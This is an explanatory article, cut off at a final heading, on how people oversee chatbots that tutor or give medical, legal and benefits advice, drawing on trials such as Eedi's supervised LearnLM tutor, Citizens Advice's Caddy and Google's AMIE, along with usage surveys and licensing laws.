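# Human oversight of chatbots that advise and teach

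## What oversight means when a chatbot advises or teaches

An advisory chatbot is a conversational AI system that gives people guidance they may act on, such as how to solve an equation, what a lab result means or how to answer a landlord. Human oversight of such a chatbot means the arrangements that let people understand, check, correct or stop what it does. Tutors, doctors and lawyers answer to head teachers, licensing boards and courts. When a chatbot does part of their work, people disagree about who should oversee it, when, and whether oversight does much good.

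The following three cases are invented. Maya, who is thirteen, practises algebra with a chatbot tutor that her school has licensed. It wrongly expands 3(x + 2) to 3x + 2, and she copies the step into her notes while her teacher is busy with another pupil. Tom, a tenant, gets home at ten in the evening to find a notice telling him to move out, and he asks a general chatbot how long he has. He could just as easily have asked it about a medical symptom, such as a tight chest. Ruth advises clients at a charity. While meeting a client, she asks a chatbot whether he would lose his housing support if his partner moved in, reads the reply, and decides what to tell him.

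Ruth's case is decision support, in which AI advises a professional who makes the decision. Her client never sees the chatbot, whereas Maya and Tom get its answer directly.

### Who builds, who offers, who asks

The developer is the company that builds the model or the chatbot; EU law calls it the "provider". The deployer is the school, clinic, charity or firm that offers the chatbot or uses it in its own work. The user is the person who receives the advice, so Ruth is a user and her client is not. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, the EU's AI Act places duties on developers (including firms that have others develop a system and then sell it under their own name) and deployers. Most of these duties concern "high-risk" systems, whose intended use puts them in the most strictly regulated category that the Act still permits. The Act requires effective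 human oversight of these systems.

One company can hold two of these roles. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a service that lets US users connect their medical records to the company's chatbot. OpenAI both built the service and offers it, so no clinic supervises its use. Tom's situation is the same. Companies can also share a role. The firm that sold Maya's school its tutor may have built it on another company's model, in which case each developer controls part of it.

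### When oversight can act

People can intervene before the chatbot sends an answer, during the conversation, after it ends, or in the system as a whole.

Prior approval means a person must accept, edit or replace the chatbot's answer before it reaches the user. If Maya's teacher had worked this way, he could have caught the bad expansion, but Maya would have had to wait for every line. Live monitoring means a person watches the conversation as it happens and can interrupt. Escalation means a conversation, or a single flagged message, is handed to a human. It takes far less attention, but it works only if the right messages get flagged.

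Later review means people check transcripts, or a sample of them, after the chatbot has given its advice. Its value depends on how quickly bad advice causes harm. If a lesson goes wrong on Tuesday, Maya's teacher can reteach it on Thursday. If Tom had asked about his chest and got a bad answer, a reviewer who read it on Thursday could have helped only later users.

Overseeing the system as a whole includes testing it, rewriting its instructions, retraining it, blocking a topic or withdrawing it. A change to the system affects every later conversation, and people can make it without having read Tom's.

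*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sorts oversight into layers along similar lines. Real-time oversight means correcting or halting single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight means reviewing many cases together and redesigning or retraining the system, or changing the task and the organisation around it. Compliance oversight means enforcing rules and contracts, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patients' reports to demand that a model be retrained. An overseer in one layer who notices a risk they cannot fix can raise it with people in another layer who can.

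Researchers define oversight differently, and not all of them include developers' work. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define it as the supervision of a system by at least one natural person, typically with authority to influence the system's operation or effects. They exclude performance monitoring and engineering decisions. Gaube and colleagues, a group that includes some of the same researchers, count developers' work on aggregate behaviour as a full layer of oversight. The broader definition fits advisory chatbots better, because for many of them only the developer can see more than one person's conversations.

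It is also unclear whether users count as overseers. Gaube and colleagues insist that oversight is deliberate, so somebody has to assign people to it and train them. Their framework allows one person to be both user and overseer, such as a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system, overrides its mistakes and reports them. Ruth could fill both roles if her charity trained her for it. Nobody assigned Tom to oversight, so calling him an overseer stretches the word. Anyone who thinks users should judge chatbot advice for themselves has to explain what would make that stretch reasonable.

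### What an overseer needs

A person at one of these points may still achieve nothing. Sterz and colleagues take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that overseers are effective if and only if they meet four conditions.

The overseer needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Ruth has it because she can ignore the reply. A reviewer whose corrections nobody reads has only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options".

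They also need epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see that a risk is present and what would reduce it. Their knowledge can be incomplete as long as it is enough for the job. Tom has the power he needs, since he can close the app, but he lacks epistemic access. He asked the chatbot because he doesn't know housing law, so he can't spot a wrong deadline.

Self-control here means that the overseer can choose a course of action and follow it, which takes attention as much as willpower. The paper's example is a person monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that anyone's attention would drift. Someone who reads hundreds of harmless tutoring transcripts a day is in much the same position.

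The last requirement is fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer has to want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. Bad faith can undermine these intentions, but so can ordinary job design. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must both pick the best candidates and correct unfairness in the software's ranking, but can correct it only by inviting people who look weaker on paper. Productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI output, which Gaube and colleagues list among the obstacles, create a similar conflict for reviewers.

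A measure that strengthens one condition can weaken another. Making overseers answer for their decisions may keep them alert, but if they must file a report each time they overrule the system, some will let a doubtful output pass to avoid the paperwork. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts the four conditions and adds principles from work psychology, on the grounds that overseers are more likely to have good intentions if their job is motivating and satisfying.

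On the account that Sterz and colleagues adopt, power, knowledge and self-control together also make a person morally responsible. A reviewer who lacks one of them is therefore not morally responsible for the errors that get through, even if the job description assigns that responsibility. Gaube and colleagues regard this as the worst way for oversight to fail: people carry the responsibility without the means to prevent harm, and everyone else believes a human is in control. The four conditions rest on conceptual argument, not measurement, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough in a given setting. The conditions are most useful as a checklist for finding why an arrangement that looks sound on paper might fail.

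### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

People can over-rely on AI by accepting wrong advice, or under-rely on it by rejecting correct advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, stress that over-reliance is a behavior rather than a feeling. A person may distrust a chatbot and still follow its advice because doing so saves an hour.

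Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and miss errors one would otherwise have caught. It is one of several causes of over-reliance. Ruth shows automation bias if she knows the housing rules but misses a mistake because the chatbot is usually right. Tom would never have caught the mistake, so his over-reliance has another cause. Sterz and colleagues point out that the bias is more likely with a reliable system, because it is then rational to turn one's attention elsewhere, and that a long run without bad consequences can lead to "learned carelessness".

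Researchers often measure the two errors separately, on the wrong answers and on the right ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and a user responds like this:

| | Right answers (80) | Wrong answers (20) |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 72 | 14 |
| User rejects | 8 | 6 |

The user accepts 14 of the 20 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 70%, and rejects 8 of the 80 correct ones, an under-reliance rate of 10%. The overall acceptance rate (86 out of 100) would not show that this user accepts most of the errors.

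The example also shows that checking answers can lead to fewer correct decisions than accepting them all. The user caught 6 wrong answers but rejected 8 right ones, so they dealt correctly with 78 answers out of 100. Accepting every answer unread would have scored 80. If *p* is the share of answers that are right, *o* the over-reliance rate and *u* the under-reliance rate, checking leads to more correct decisions than accepting everything only when (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*) is larger than *p* × *u*. Here the two values are 0.06 and 0.08.

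Counting every mistake equally is crude. The user avoids 6 bad answers but also rejects 8 good ones, which is worthwhile if acting on a wrong answer is more than a third worse than ignoring a right one. That will often be true for chest pain but may not be for homework, although rejecting an answer does little harm if the pupil then asks the teacher.

If the chatbot improves to 90 right answers in 100 and the user's habits stay the same, the user catches 3 errors but discards 9 good answers. Checking then leaves them 6 answers worse off than blind acceptance, up from 2. In-Mind makes the same point with an imaginary hospital tool, DocBot, which diagnoses 90% of cases correctly. Doctors who manage 80% may often not know which of its diagnoses to overrule. The most demanding standard in Gaube and colleagues is "synergy", where person and machine together do better than either alone. It is hard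 to meet because people checking an accurate chatbot can discard more good answers than they catch errors. These figures are hypothetical, and it takes experiments to measure how people actually score.

Real conversations don't always fit the table. An adviser who already believed what the chatbot told her has accepted its answer without relying on it, so some researchers record a person's opinion first and count how often they switch. Others use the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the AI's answer as a fraction of the gap between that answer and their first one. If Ruth first guesses that her client is due £60 a week, the chatbot's figure is £100 and she settles on £90, the weight is 30/40, or 0.75. This measure works only for numerical answers. Ibrahim and colleagues note that chatbot answers can also be partly correct, or concern matters with no agreed right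 answer. A reply that has the law right but the deadline wrong, for example, fits in neither column of the table.

### How many people ask

Pew Research Center's *Why Don't Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026) reports that 49% of US adults surveyed in February 2026 said they ever use chatbots. The share was 66% among those aged 18 to 29 and 23% among those 65 and over.

The best count of chatbot use for learning is a little old. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used software to classify about 1.1 million ChatGPT messages from May 2024 to June 2025, and 10.2% were requests for tutoring or teaching. At the volume of June 2025, that would be nearly 270 million messages a day. The sample leaves out users who give their age as under 18 and accounts on education plans, so a pupil like Maya is excluded on both counts. More recently, OpenAI's *From asking to doing*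 (2026) put the number of people using ChatGPT above 1 billion and still listed practical guidance, the category that contains tutoring, among the leading uses. The company's newest release, *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026 but again covers only accounts that individuals generally manage. These numbers therefore largely omit the chatbots that schools, clinics and firms run for other people, which are the ones that have a deployer to oversee them.

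Health is the best documented use. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), from the US health policy research organisation KFF, found that 32% of adults had used chatbots for this purpose in the past year. Most wanted quick advice, but trouble affording or reaching care also played a part, particularly for younger adults. Pew's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reported that nearly all the people who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, though this doesn't show that the information was correct. *Chatbot AI e salute*, from the Italian site TecnoAndroid, cites Pew as finding that 28% of Americans use chatbots to get health information quickly, 25% to find the cause of a symptom and 22% because it is free.

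OpenAI's own worldwide totals are much larger. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 40 million people a day asked healthcare questions in January, and by July OpenAI was citing more than 300 million people a week with health-related questions. Both figures come from a company promoting its health tools, and "healthcare" and "health-related" may not cover the same questions. If each of the 40 million people sent one question and a reviewer spent one minute on it, approving every answer in advance would take more than 83,000 reviewers working eight-hour days.

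Personal and legal advice are harder to count. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a random sample of 1 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026. About 6% asked what the person should do in their own life. Of these, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Legal questions were not among these top four topics, so they made up less than 11% of the guidance conversations. Personal topics also seem to be a small share of ChatGPT use, where Chatterji and colleagues put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages.

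Even a small share of conversations can include serious requests. The Social and Language Technologies Lab, an outside group whose early results Anthropic published in 2026, found that people handed over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of Claude conversations. They were most likely to do this when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money. Anthropic also found that some people told Claude they used AI because they could not reach or afford a professional, and only 22% of people mentioned having sought help elsewhere.

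Some advice has no obvious professional to check it. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports on an October survey of 5,273 adults, in which 8% said they used chatbots for information about the midterm elections. Of those, 40%, or roughly 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote.

### Five views on who should oversee

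Advocates of prior approval want a qualified professional to accept, edit or replace a chatbot's advice before anyone acts on it. Others would give responsibility for oversight to the school, clinic, charity or firm that offers the chatbot, because it knows the people it serves and can set the rules, read the transcripts and take over a conversation. A third group would rely on the developer, who can change the system for every user at once, including the many who don't use it through an institution. Some would leave the judgement to users and focus on helping them tell good advice from bad. Sceptics doubt that any individual reviewer catches enough errors to count as a safeguard, and they want evidence that oversight works before anyone relies on it.

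## The view that a qualified person should approve the advice first

In many countries, only people with a licence may tell a particular person what illness they have and how to treat it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google, starts from that rule. A licence shows that its holder has passed the exams, and a licensing board can take it away. A chatbot has no licence, so someone who does should answer for any such advice it gives, which is hard to do without having read it.

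Medicine already has a precedent for this. Physicians oversee nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who see patients themselves while the physician stays accountable for the diagnosis and the plan. In some settings the physician must also co-sign the prescriptions, tests and referrals that these colleagues and junior doctors propose. Advocates of prior approval would have a physician sign off on a chatbot's advice in the same way.

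This view is most persuasive when the user, like Tom the tenant, can't spot a wrong deadline. A housing lawyer who read the answer first could correct the date before Tom acted on it.

The comparison with junior staff is weaker than it seems. Vedadi and colleagues describe three arrangements for nurse practitioners and similar staff in the United States. Some practise with no physician involved, some work under a written agreement that may include audits of their charts or prescriptions, and some work under direct supervision. So physicians do not check everyone's work indefinitely, and anyone who relies on the comparison should say what record would earn a chatbot the same freedom. One reply is that no record would be enough, because a chatbot, unlike an independent nurse practitioner, can't answer for its mistakes, however rare they are. This reply bases the view on accountability instead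 of error rates, so better models do not weaken it. Advocates who care mainly about errors have to show that approval catches them.

### Approving every message

In the strictest form of prior approval, a person must approve each chatbot message before the user sees it. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) tested this approach with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. Eedi is an online mathematics platform, and LearnLM was a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash trained further for teaching.

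When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help. 91 pupils always got a pre-written hint. For the other 74, the platform randomly assigned each session to either a chat with a human tutor or a chat in which LearnLM drafted the messages and a tutor checked them. The same 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, did both jobs.

In a supervised chat, the platform sent LearnLM the question, the pupil's wrong answer and the misconception that had probably caused it. LearnLM drafted a short question meant to lead the pupil to the mistake without giving the answer away. The tutor approved the draft, edited it or wrote a new one before the pupil saw anything. Tutors had to keep revising until they would have been happy to send the message as their own. This process happened about eight times in a typical session.

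LearnLM produced 3,617 drafts. Tutors sent 74.4% of them untouched, or 76.4% if one counts changes of one or two characters, which were nearly always a deleted or swapped emoji. (Eedi's news page on the trial gives a different approval rate; these figures come from the full report.)

Tutors edited LearnLM's messages mostly for reasons other than wrong mathematics. The most common reason was pace, which accounted for 44.3% of edits. LearnLM tended to ask pupils to explain answers they had already got right, and some of them just wanted to leave. Another 33.6% of edits made a message clearer or fitted it better to the question, and 19.5% changed the tone. One tutor missed being able to greet a pupil she had already helped twice, because LearnLM had no record of earlier sessions.

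The tutors found no harmful content and only five factual errors. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3, and another contained a stray Chinese word. But the count seems to come from a second look at the 926 drafts that tutors had changed, so it would leave out any wrong draft that a tutor approved without noticing the error. LearnLM may have made more errors than the tutors caught.

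Pupils who had a supervised LearnLM chat answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a chat with a tutor alone and 56.2% after a hint. The gap of 5.5 percentage points between the two kinds of chat has a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to +12.4, so it could be zero or slightly negative. The LearnLM Team put the probability that supervised LearnLM was better at 93.6%. When pupils retried the original question, the two chat groups did about equally well (93.0% with supervised LearnLM and 91.2% with a tutor alone). Some tutors said they had picked up new ways of questioning from LearnLM's drafts. If they used these when tutoring alone, the trial would have understated LearnLM's advantage.

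No pupil in the trial used LearnLM without a tutor checking it. The results therefore suggest that a supervised chatbot can teach about as well as a tutor, but they can't show what the supervision added. The tutors' changes to a quarter of the messages may have made the chats effective, or pupils might have learned just as much from the raw drafts, or even more, since nobody would have cut the Socratic questions short. A school could reasonably refuse to try unchecked drafts on thirteen-year-olds before anyone knew what the drafts contained. That reason for refusing is weaker now that tutors have read 3,617 of them.

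The model is also old. When the report came out, Google was already telling anyone who wanted to repeat the trial to use Gemini 2.5 Pro. Later models presumably make fewer arithmetic mistakes, but most edits were about patience, context and tone, and there is less reason to assume that the need for those edits will fall as quickly.

### Approving the answer before an adviser sees it

Ruth's client never talks to a chatbot, and neither do the clients of advisers who use Caddy, a tool built at Citizens Advice in Greater Manchester. Citizens Advice is a network of charities in England and Wales that gives free help with problems such as benefits, debt and housing. Trainees there used to message a supervisor when they couldn't handle a case, but as demand grew, the supervisors could not keep up.

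Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes how Caddy changed the routine. An adviser types in a client's question. Caddy searches two trusted sources, the government's website and the charity's own guidance, and drafts an answer with links. A supervisor reads the draft, adds comments and presses thumbs up or thumbs down. If the supervisor approves, the adviser gets the answer and comments, then explains the answer to the client in their own words. In March 2025 Caddy used Anthropic's Claude, according to *Building Caddy*, an interview on the website of SCVO, Scotland's umbrella body for charities.

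*Caddy*, a project summary from the UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence and its partners, gives the first results of a randomised trial. Supervisors could pass on 80% of the answers without revision, and approved answers came back in about four minutes. Advisers who had Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times more likely to resolve the client's issue. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that the results came from more than 1,000 calls. The results reflect Caddy and the supervisor working together, so here too it is hard to say how much the review contributed.

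The 80% is an approval rate, though Stanford Law School treats it as an accuracy rate. It includes wrong answers whose mistakes the supervisor overlooked, and leaves out correct answers rejected for bad wording. Still, if a fifth of the answers needed more work, that is a better argument for keeping a supervisor than anything in the Eedi trial, because a client who gets the wrong answer about benefits may lose money.

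Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice was asked whether the supervisor was an unnecessary step and whether the money would be better spent on training. In answers that SCVO published, he called the step a crucial safeguard where accuracy matters most. He also gave a regulatory reason. Organisations that give immigration advice in the UK need accreditation, at that time from the Office of the Immigration Services Commissioner. Because a supervisor inside the accredited organisation validates each answer, Citizens Advice can maintain that Caddy does not itself give advice. This reason for requiring the supervisor's approval would apply even if every draft were perfect.

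Citizens Advice built Caddy because it was short of supervisors, but some advisers who tried it complained about waiting for supervisors. The charity began to explore letting experienced advisers approve answers themselves in low-risk cases. It also planned a bank of vetted answers that would need no further review and might one day go straight to clients. A supervisor would still approve each answer in advance, but only once instead of every time it was used. This suits questions that have the same answer for everybody, but it would not help much with Ruth's question, where the answer depends on her client's income and on who is moving in.

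The rule may already have loosened. According to the summary of the trial, advisers and supervisors always review Caddy's answers. *Building better frontline services*, a later government overview of its AI tools, reports that Caddy supports more than 40 local offices, with over 70 more waiting, and that it routes answers for human checks "when needed". Neither source explains the difference, which may only be a change of wording. If practice has changed, it matters who decides that a check is needed, and whether they decide before or after reading the answer.

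### Signing off later

Eedi's tutors and Caddy's supervisors have to be on hand within minutes. Vedadi and colleagues wanted a physician to be able to approve the advice hours later, so they split the consultation in two. Their system is a version of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a Google chatbot that interviews patients. They call it g-AMIE, the "g" standing for guardrails, and built it on Gemini 2.0 Flash. It works like this:

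1. The chatbot takes the patient's history, asks further questions to narrow down the possible diagnoses, and reads back a summary for the patient to correct.
2. A separate AI component, the guardrail agent, checks every reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient, the agent rewrites it, with up to three attempts per turn.
3. Another component writes a clinical note covering what the patient reported, any measurements, an assessment and a plan. It also drafts a message telling the patient the likely diagnosis and the next steps.
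4. A physician opens a review screen that shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Actors playing patients presented each of 60 invented cases three times, once to g-AMIE, once to a physician with only a few years of independent practice, and once to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to avoid giving advice during the interview. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had done the interview, and another group graded the results.

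The graders found that g-AMIE kept to the rule in 90% of its interviews, compared with 91.7% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 71.7% for the early-career physicians. However, what counts as medical advice is not always clear. When three people labelled an earlier set of conversations for medical advice, their agreement was 80%. The rule can also leave a worried patient waiting for the physician. When one actor asked whether the trouble could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but declined to discuss it.

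The reviewing physicians sent g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. The rate was the same for messages from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 80% for those from the early-career physicians. Graders rated the overall quality of the combined result favourably in 68.3% of cases when g-AMIE had done the interview, against 43.3% and 35.0% for the two human groups.

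Unlike the Eedi trial, this study provides some evidence of what the review itself added, because the graders saw each note before and after the physician's edits. In g-AMIE's 60 cases, the edits made the diagnosis less appropriate in 13 (21.7%), better in 4 (6.7%) and neither better nor worse in 43. Editing improved the diagnosis more often when a person had written the note, in 20% of the early-career physicians' cases and about 17% of the others. This fits the idea that reviewers are more likely to improve weak drafts and worsen strong ones, although Vedadi and colleagues warn that regression towards the mean could partly explain it.

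The reviewers reliably corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, and their edits improved the plans for follow-up. But they tended to make the choice of tests worse, and the graders thought the reviewers had not made the right edits to 43.3% of the messages to patients.

The strength of this evidence against delayed sign-off depends on how much one trusts the graders. They were also physicians, and may simply have disagreed with the reviewers about good care. Some reviewers also edited with billing or hospital records in mind, which the graders may not have done. The reviewers had no training for the task and couldn't ask the patient a quick question from the review screen. The study is weak evidence that review does harm, but better evidence that an experienced physician's sign-off doesn't by itself improve a diagnosis. Researchers can test that more directly by planting errors in AI advice.

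### Watching the conversation live

Live monitoring belongs with this view because a qualified person is present before the user can act on the advice. It is not strictly prior approval, since the user sees each answer as soon as the chatbot writes it. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) used live monitoring in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, when they moved AMIE from actors to real patients at a large Boston clinic.

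Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. This version did tell patients what their illness might be, as something to raise with their doctor. An unseen physician watched the patient's screen over a video call throughout the chat. The physician had to step in if there was an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else, if the chat caused serious distress, if there was potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the physician spoke with the patient on the same call and corrected any mistakes. A different clinician then saw the patient at the appointment.

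The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations, but they spoke up on three occasions, either during the chat or at the end. They asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and corrected AMIE's mistake in treating a past operation as upcoming. The first two are the kind of help a supervisor is there to give, but a count of stopped conversations doesn't include them.

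It is encouraging that none of the 100 conversations had to be stopped, but a sample that small can't rule out a modest rate of serious problems. If 3% of conversations needed to be stopped, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). The clinic has roughly 40,000 patients. If each had one such chat, a 3% rate would mean 1,200 stops.

The patients were also easier cases than those a public chatbot meets, and the study would not have included Tom, who asked about his tight chest late at night. Clinic staff had already judged that none of the patients needed emergency care, and the study excluded patients who were known to be pregnant or had mental health complaints. Patients also needed a laptop or desktop computer. Two people got past the exclusions because they wanted to talk about something other than the reason on their chart, and they left the study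 partway through their chats.

Seven physicians shared the supervision, at about 14 chats each, which is too few to show whether a supervisor stays alert through hundreds of uneventful conversations. They described their role as mostly observing, and most of their practical problems were with logins, microphones and screen sharing. The next safeguard was review by clinicians, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned after the appointments, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary.

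The study used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later model than those in the Eedi and g-AMIE trials, but switched to the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash halfway through because responses were slow. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases and put it first in 56%. Graders who did not know who had written each treatment plan found no significant difference in safety between AMIE's plans and the clinicians', but they thought the clinicians' plans were more practical and better value. Researchers did not show AMIE's plans to patients or clinicians, so the live supervisors never had to deal with them.

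A French system called Mo combines elements of monitoring a chatbot and approving its advice. According to Vedadi and colleagues, the health company Alan assigns each conversation to a general practitioner, who must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over. The patient gets an answer straight away, and a bad answer goes uncorrected for at most 15 minutes if the doctor reviews it on time and notices the problem.

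### Laws that require a licensed person

Some lawmakers have required a licensed professional's involvement, starting with therapy. In August 2025, Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or communicate therapeutically with clients. They must also review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000.

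The Illinois law therefore requires prior approval for one task and forbids another outright. A therapist could use something like the second half of g-AMIE, in which software drafts a plan and a professional signs it. The Boston arrangement, in which a chatbot talks to the client while a professional watches, would seem to break the law if the conversation were therapy. The Act also exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so it is arguable whether the Act covers a general chatbot that people confide in. Colorado's HB26-1195 (2026) also reserves therapy to licensed people. New York's bill S7263 would rely on liability instead.

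Since 2016, US federal law has exempted some software that supports health professionals' decisions from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which applies this test, reasoned in 2022 guidance (since revised) that software for urgent decisions fails it because a clinician would have no time for the review. The exemption covers only software for professionals, so a chatbot that advises patients directly doesn't qualify.

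The FDA's test encourages designs that let clinicians check a recommendation, such as showing the sources or the transcript beside it. But the test only concerns whether clinicians could check, so a product can pass even if most of the clinicians who use it accept its recommendations without looking at the basis for them.

### Cost and delay

The most common objection to prior approval is that it relies on professionals, whose scarcity is part of why people turn to chatbots. The four workflows differ a good deal in how much of a professional's time they need.

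| Workflow | When a qualified person must be free | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|
| LearnLM at Eedi | Throughout the chat, for every message | About 41 sessions an hour per tutor instead of 35, in a simulation |
| Caddy | Within minutes of each question | About 4 minutes per answer instead of 10 |
| g-AMIE | Any time after the interview | About 40% less physician time than a full text consultation |
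| AMIE in Boston | For the whole chat | A second physician, on top of the normal appointment |

None of these figures is very solid. Stanford Law School describes Caddy's drop from 10 minutes to 4 as a saving of 50%, but it is 60%. The time an adviser waits also differs from the time a supervisor spends. The comparison for g-AMIE uses consultations from an earlier study. g-AMIE's reviewers also found the work tiring, probably in part because its notes were longer than those people wrote.

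The Eedi figure comes from an exercise after the trial in which six tutors took on chats with six colleagues who played pupils. A new chat began every minute until the tutor pressed a help button or left someone waiting for more than a minute. Tutors spent longer on each supervised chat (5.1 minutes, against 3.9 when tutoring alone) but could handle 3.5 at once instead of 2.3. The exercise measured how many chats a tutor could handle at once, but nobody checked whether tutors at that limit still noticed a wrong number.

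The LearnLM Team also estimated the cost of each session. A supervised session cost about 86 pence, against just under £1 for a tutor alone. The model accounted for only 0.37 pence of the 86, so more than 99% of the cost was the tutor's time. Requiring a tutor to approve every message therefore gives up nearly all of the saving that makes a chatbot attractive. A school short of money will want to know how much the tutor's approval improves the teaching, but nobody can give it a figure, because the Eedi trial had no arm in which the model taught unsupervised.

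Delay is a separate problem because more money doesn't always solve it. At ten in the evening, Tom may be unable to reach an adviser at any price, so a rule that allows him only approved advice would leave him with none until morning. An advocate of approval can accept that delay for the notice to move out, because a night's wait is rarely as bad as acting on the wrong deadline. A clinician can approve the most important advice about chest pain, which is to get emergency help, in advance for everyone, so that nobody faces a terrible wait for it. Citizens Advice hoped to do much the same with its bank of vetted answers. Only advice that depends on the person's own circumstances has to wait.

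Another way to save professionals' time is to send them only the hard questions. ASHABot, which Vedadi and colleagues also describe, answers community health workers in India over WhatsApp. If it can't answer a question, it sends the question to a group of nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. This needs far fewer midwives than checking every answer would. But it depends on the chatbot detecting when it can't answer correctly, because the midwives never see the wrong answers it gives confidently.

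## The view that the school, clinic or firm offering the chatbot should supervise it

A school can supervise a chatbot without approving every answer. It can choose the chatbot's teaching materials, decide who may use it and for what, read some of the conversations afterwards, and withdraw it if they go badly. Supporters of this view want the organization offering the chatbot to do this work because it is closest to the people who get the advice.

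The deployer knows things about its users that a developer with a billion users learns only if somebody types them in. Maya's teacher knows that she missed the lesson on brackets, and a hospital knows which of its patients take blood thinners. The deployer also picks the task, which matters at least as much as the model. A model that does little harm when it quizzes pupils on French verbs could do a lot when it recommends who moves down a class. The deployer also has staff nearby, so if Maya copies a wrong step into her notes, her teacher can sit down with her the next day. The developer can at best improve the tutor for later pupils.

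This kind of oversight should also take less staff time than having a tutor approve every message in each session. A teacher might need an hour to set up a chatbot for a class, but only has to do it once, however many messages the pupils send.

The view does nothing for Tom, whose chatbot has no deployer apart from its developer.

### What a deployer can control

A deployer can usually give a chatbot standing instructions, which users don't see, and a set of documents to answer from. Citizens Advice, for example, chose Caddy's sources. A school could upload its lesson plans so that the tutor teaches long division the way the teacher does. Good sources reduce errors, but a chatbot can still give a wrong answer from a correct page, and somebody has to keep the pages current. If a charity forgets to replace last year's table when benefit rates change in April, its chatbot will quote the wrong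 figures and link to the old table as its source.

The deployer can also limit the topics its chatbot covers. A school might tell a maths tutor to decline questions about anything else, and a clinic might forbid its chatbot from suggesting doses. Limits that are too tight fail the people who most need help. If a pupil mentions during a fractions exercise that she is afraid to go home, the tutor should not reply that it only does maths.

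A chatbot with topic limits therefore needs a way to bring in a human, such as a button that calls a teacher or an automatic alert when a message suggests danger. The deployer also has to decide who responds and during which hours. If a school promises pupils that someone will be available at ten in the evening, it has to pay someone to work then.

A teacher dashboard summarises many conversations to show who is stuck, who has stopped working and which question nobody in the class can answer. It is good at showing that a student spent twenty minutes on brackets, but unlikely to show that the chatbot taught her the wrong rule, because software that could recognise the mistake would probably not have made it.

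Someone has to read transcripts to find mistakes of that kind. Suppose 1% of conversations contain bad advice, and a reviewer who always recognises it reads *n* conversations picked at random from a very large number. The chance of finding at least one bad conversation is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 39% for 50 conversations. To reach 95%, the reviewer must read 299, which takes about 15 hours at three minutes each. If only one conversation in 10,000 contains bad advice, the same 15 hours of reading give a 3% chance of finding it.

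Random sampling works well for finding mistakes that a chatbot makes repeatedly, such as misreading the school's marking scheme, because one transcript can expose a fault that affects everyone. But it is likely to miss a single pupil in danger. Reviewers can improve their chances of finding that pupil by choosing conversations that users rated badly or left abruptly, although they then learn less about how common errors are.

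Finally, the deployer can switch the chatbot off for its own users the same day, without waiting for the developer to agree that anything is wrong. This power is less useful if users have no good alternative. For example, a clinic that closed its telephone line when it introduced the chatbot will hesitate to switch the chatbot off.

### What teachers ask for

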